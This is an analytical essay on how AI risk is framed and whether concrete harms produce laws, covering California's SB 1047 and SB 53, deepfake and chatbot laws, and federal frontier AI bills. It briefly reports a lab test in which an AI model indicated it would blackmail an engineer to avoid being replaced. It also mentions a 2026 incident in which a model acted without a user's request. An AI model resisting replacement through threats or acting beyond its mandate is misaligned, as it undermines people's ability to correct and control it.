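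The evidence that describing the remedy raises support is somewhat stronger than the evidence for describing the risk concretely. The pooled experiments by Reynolds and colleagues measured support for policies directly, and the gain of 4 points is a little larger than the best result for policy support in the 63-country climate experiment. Ward's stories about individual victims raised concern only slightly, and adding percentages to a forecast of job losses made AI seem less threatening. But the pooled experiments did not include AI regulation. They also tested whether people believed that a policy works, rather than whether they knew its details. A vague claim such as "This law will prevent disasters" implies that the law is very effective, while a precise account of a reporting requirement may leave readers wondering what good it would do.

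In the institute's survey, more detailed proposals had less support than short statements. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the question described at length and attributed to a senator from each party, had 69% support. A proposal to give the federal AI testing office a permanent basis in law had 64%. Leaving out people who were unsure raises these figures to about 83% and 79%, compared with 91% to 93% for the three short statements. However, the detailed questions also included objections and did not use the agree-or-disagree format, so the extra detail may not explain the lower support.

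Detail could still reduce support for a proposal, because it gives opponents something specific to criticise. In the experiments that Reynolds and colleagues combined, evidence against a policy lowered support by about 6 points and evidence for it raised support by about 4, though the difference in size could be due to chance. People who follow a real campaign hear both kinds of evidence, so the effects could roughly cancel out.

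## Two kinds of law: catastrophic risk in California, and harm to children and victims of deepfakes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against AI catastrophes in September 2024 and signed a weaker one a year later. In 2025, Congress and California also passed laws about fabricated sexual images and about chatbots that befriend children, after victims and parents had told legislators their stories. Whether a harm has known victims doesn't fully explain which bills became law. Newsom also vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots, and nobody could name a victim of the catastrophes covered by the 2025 law on catastrophic risk.

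### Turning catastrophe into numbers

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. A court can't enforce a duty to avoid "the risk of extinction", so the bill had to specify which harms counted. The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered "critical harms" that an AI model causes or materially enables:

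- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", but its successor, SB 53, did. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or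 theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Both definitions state a mechanism but no date, identified victim or precedent. Neither mentions extinction. Extinction would qualify, but so would an attack that seriously injured 51 people, and applying the law doesn't require agreement on how likely extinction is. People with very different fears can therefore support the same text, as they could with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement.

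SB 53 is also more explicit than SB 1047 about loss of control, probably the most disputed threat. SB 1047's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and SB 53's findings add "loss of control". SB 53 became law even though it included this more speculative danger.

### "Hypothetical" or "tangible"

Some supporters of SB 1047 mentioned extinction, though the bill's text didn't. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of human extinction. The analysis also quoted the 22-word statement in full. One of the bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

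Opponents used this association. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies" and compared it to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024). In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". She contrasted these with "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses.

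Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. Risks of the *Terminator* kind, he wrote, were not its focus. He also listed nine other bills before the legislature on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, and explained that California usually considers such proposals one at a time instead of in a large package.

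Wiener's examples made the threat more concrete, but they answered only part of Lofgren's complaint. She had said there was little scientific evidence that AI would cause mass casualties, and describing how it might do so doesn't provide that evidence. She also had objections that don't depend on how anyone describes the danger. She thought the technical standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for other people's misuse. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) likewise called the bill flawed because it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them.

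### Three questions about one bill

Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047. In July, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, found 59% support for the bill. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll by the firm Bold Decision that found only 28% support, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, by AIPI, reports that 62% were in favour. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 Californians online.

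| Poll (2024) | Dangers in the question | Drawbacks in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, "catastrophic harm" | Red tape, less innovation, companies leaving, burden on small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | None | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, companies and jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |
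| AIPI with Ball, September | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Power concentrated in fewer companies, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

The 34-point gap between the Chamber's poll and the joint poll is far too large to be due to chance. Legislators amended the bill between the two polls, but most people hadn't read either version, so differences in the questions are the more likely cause.

The Chamber's question included no reason to support the bill and no mention of safety. Just before it, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. In the question itself, they read that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for disobeying "state bureaucrats". But SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to expensive modifications of them. In the final version, the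 largest penalties were 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and they applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Fines in the tens of millions were therefore possible, but few people would call a company that spends $100 million on one model a small startup.

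A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener called it a manipulative question about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that AIPI's question was much fairer, though one could dispute its choice of arguments.

Ball's involvement makes the September result the most credible of the three. The question mentioned the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, and a real opponent had accepted its arguments against the bill. Support was still about as high as in AIPI's own July poll. The joint poll's wording was not necessarily neutral, though. The drawbacks it listed were fairly abstract ("centralization of power") and the dangers were easy to picture, while the drawbacks in the Chamber's poll were jobs and fines. Concrete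 detail may help whichever side uses it, but the questions differ in too many ways to test this.

Other results from the same surveys show how loosely people held these opinions:

- In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it and 52% wanted Newsom to sign it. More people were unsure on both questions.
- Also in July, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, but only 53% supported the new government division that would oversee compliance. The Chamber's question began with a new agency.
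- In September, support for the bill's side fell from 62% to 54% when people weighed a longer list of arguments, including that laws should focus on current harms, and to 48% when they read who was on each side.

The Chamber also reported that voters preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. The condition about Congress probably explains much of the reversal, because people who prefer federal policy may still choose state policy when there is no federal one.

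The bill's sponsors had even higher figures. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports 80% support nationally and cites an earlier Californian poll with 77% in favour. All but one of these polls pointed towards signing the bill, but a politician could find a poll to justify either decision.

### What the veto objected to

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the final Senate vote, according to Bustamante. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

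*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) seems to only partly support the idea that concrete harms produce laws. Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI", and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

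His main stated objection was to the bill's scope. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It would also have held large models to strict standards whether or not they were used for anything risky, even for basic tasks.

This objection can't fully explain why Newsom vetoed the earlier bill but signed SB 53, which has the same feature. SB 53 uses the same threshold of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it even though the California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups complained about this, quoting a warning against such thresholds from the expert group he had set up after the veto.

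The bills differed much more in how much they required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the second bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, but large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results |
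| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Some companies and trade groups also viewed SB 53 more favorably than SB 1047. Anthropic had written that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped just short of endorsing it. It fully supported SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, were willing to drop their opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it.

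There were also more precedents by then, though only from laboratories. The committee's 2025 analysis describes a test in which an AI model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In another experiment, researchers altered a drug-design program to search for toxic molecules, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. These cases may have made the danger easier to believe. But several of them predated SB 1047, and the lower cost to companies is a simpler explanation for Newsom's change of mind.

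Newsom didn't present the law as a response to a concrete threat either. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) promises "commonsense guardrails" and public trust. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, or use the word "catastrophic", which appears throughout the law. When the bill succeeded, the governor described its purpose in vaguer terms than its opponents had used a year before.

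New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined catastrophe much as California did and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

Such compromises can affect what developers must report when something goes wrong. Before SB 53 passed, legislators limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts as its own category of reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was injured in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted a separate category, for models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. SB 1047, which was vetoed, had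 a broader category for models that act without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It was therefore probably better suited to the Hugging Face break-in, the first well-known incident of this kind, than SB 53, the law that replaced it.

### A law about fabricated images

The Take It Down Act began with victims describing what had happened to them. In October 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and several of her friends, and shared them on Snapchat. Berry and her mother, Anna McAdams, took the case to Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Berry, McAdams and Francesca Mani, a New Jersey teenager with a similar experience, campaigned for it publicly.

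The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule closely fits Berry's story, because her family had struggled for months to get the images taken down, and Snapchat acted only after Cruz's office intervened. Unlike *The Day After*, her account explained both the harm and the remedy.

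The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. The families' testimony surely helped to get the bill noticed, but the bill had other advantages. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress was extending a familiar rule, and no company had to change how it trained an AI model. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap supported the bill, and the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. Its main opponents were civil liberties groups, which feared that people would use false requests to have lawful material removed.

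Another bill for the same victims, the DEFIANCE Act, would have let them sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

### Parents and chatbots

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Both lawsuits allege that the companies' chatbots contributed to the deaths.

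California's SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate a social relationship. It requires their operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think they are talking to a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

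Garcia testified for the bill and appeared with Padilla in public. Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit had made her son's death widely known but before Adam Raine died, so the Raine case can't have inspired it. The case became public about two weeks before the final votes in September, and may have added urgency. Days after those votes, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Newsom signed SB 243 in October.

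Legislators weakened the bill even though its best-known advocate was a grieving parent. They removed an early version's restriction on using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. Some child safety groups withdrew their support because they thought the final version did too little.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill about the same danger. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said he shared the bill's aim but feared its restrictions were so broad that they could amount to a ban on minors using these products.

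### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Child safety was among the main arguments against the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz, who was leading the effort to keep the moratorium. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety, among others. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child safety advocates objected that companies could use this phrase to attack almost any rule. Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium altogether, saying it could let technology companies continue to exploit children,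 musicians and other creators, and conservatives.

Polls from the time suggest why protecting children was a useful argument against the moratorium. In a survey for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, summarised in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, while 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. Part of this difference probably comes from people's tendency to agree with statements. Both organisations wanted the moratorium to fail, and Common Sense Media published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) while the Senate was considering the measure.

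Fewer senators were convinced than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it as an intrusion on states' powers, and Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Child safety was probably necessary to Blackburn's decision, but it was not the only reason the Senate removed the moratorium.

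Still, the vote also helped to protect laws on catastrophic risk, because a moratorium would have threatened laws like SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Few senators had catastrophe in mind, but concern about children had the kind of spillover that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for. But the protection was limited. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a federal law to override many state AI laws. It told officials to exempt child safety laws from their proposal, and it included no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

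The two causes also share supporters. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute registered support for SB 53, alongside groups that worry about extinction.

### Do concrete harms produce laws?

The four Californian bills come close to a comparison of two kinds of harm and two levels of strictness, with the same governor deciding each time:

| | Stricter bill | Lighter bill |
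|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| Children and chatbots | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 243, signed in 2025 |

Newsom's decisions on all four bills match how much each demanded of companies, and are unrelated to whether the harm had known victims. Four bills are too few to establish a rule, and calling one bill stricter than another hides many differences. SB 243 is not especially lenient, since it lets individuals sue, while SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Newsom also decided on the other three bills after a year of debate about SB 1047. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that laws get signed because they address a concrete harm.

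Bills about existing harms can also fail to become law. After years of testimony from bereaved parents, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill about social media, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. Two of the nine bills that Wiener listed in his reply to Lofgren, one on discrimination by automated systems and one on labelling AI-generated content, did not reach Newsom's desk in 2024.

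People who compare only the laws that passed will miss such failures, because a victim's story is soon forgotten if it doesn't lead to a law. Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills at the start of California's 2024 session, of which about 30 were still pending in August. Researchers could learn more by recording, for every bill, how concrete the harm was, what compliance would cost, which companies opposed it and whether a similar law already existed. With 50 bills they might detect a large effect of concreteness, though probably not a modest one, and they would still have to separate it from the effects of the other features, which tend to occur together with it. For example, a harm that has already happened usually has a familiar legal remedy, and familiar remedies are often cheaper.

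Victims' testimony may still matter. Without Berry and her mother, Cruz might have worked on something else, and Garcia was a public advocate for SB 243 whom few politicians would want to oppose. Testimony may influence which problems legislators take up more than how much they are willing to require. Ward's experiment with stories about individual victims measured neither effect. A legislator who meets a parent may also respond quite differently from someone who reads a short story in an online survey.

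### Frontier AI bills in Congress

By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing rules on catastrophic risk that went well beyond SB 53. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

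Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is stricter than anything in SB 1047. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

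The sponsors of these bills make essentially the same argument Wiener made in 2024, that the government should be able to identify a dangerous model and stop it before anyone is hurt. But they can now cite events as well as forecasts. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such actions were hypothetical in 2024, but what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that description.

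Voters seem willing to defend both kinds of rules. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (May 2026) reported that majorities in the Californian district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, opposed his efforts to weaken chatbot safety laws and protections against catastrophic AI risks. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its poll is about keeping existing protections, which voters may support more readily than a new regulator.

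If precedents matter more than costs, the federal bills should do better than SB 1047 did, even though they would require more. If costs matter more, Congress will probably weaken the bills or let them fail, as legislators did with several of the bills that victims spoke for.
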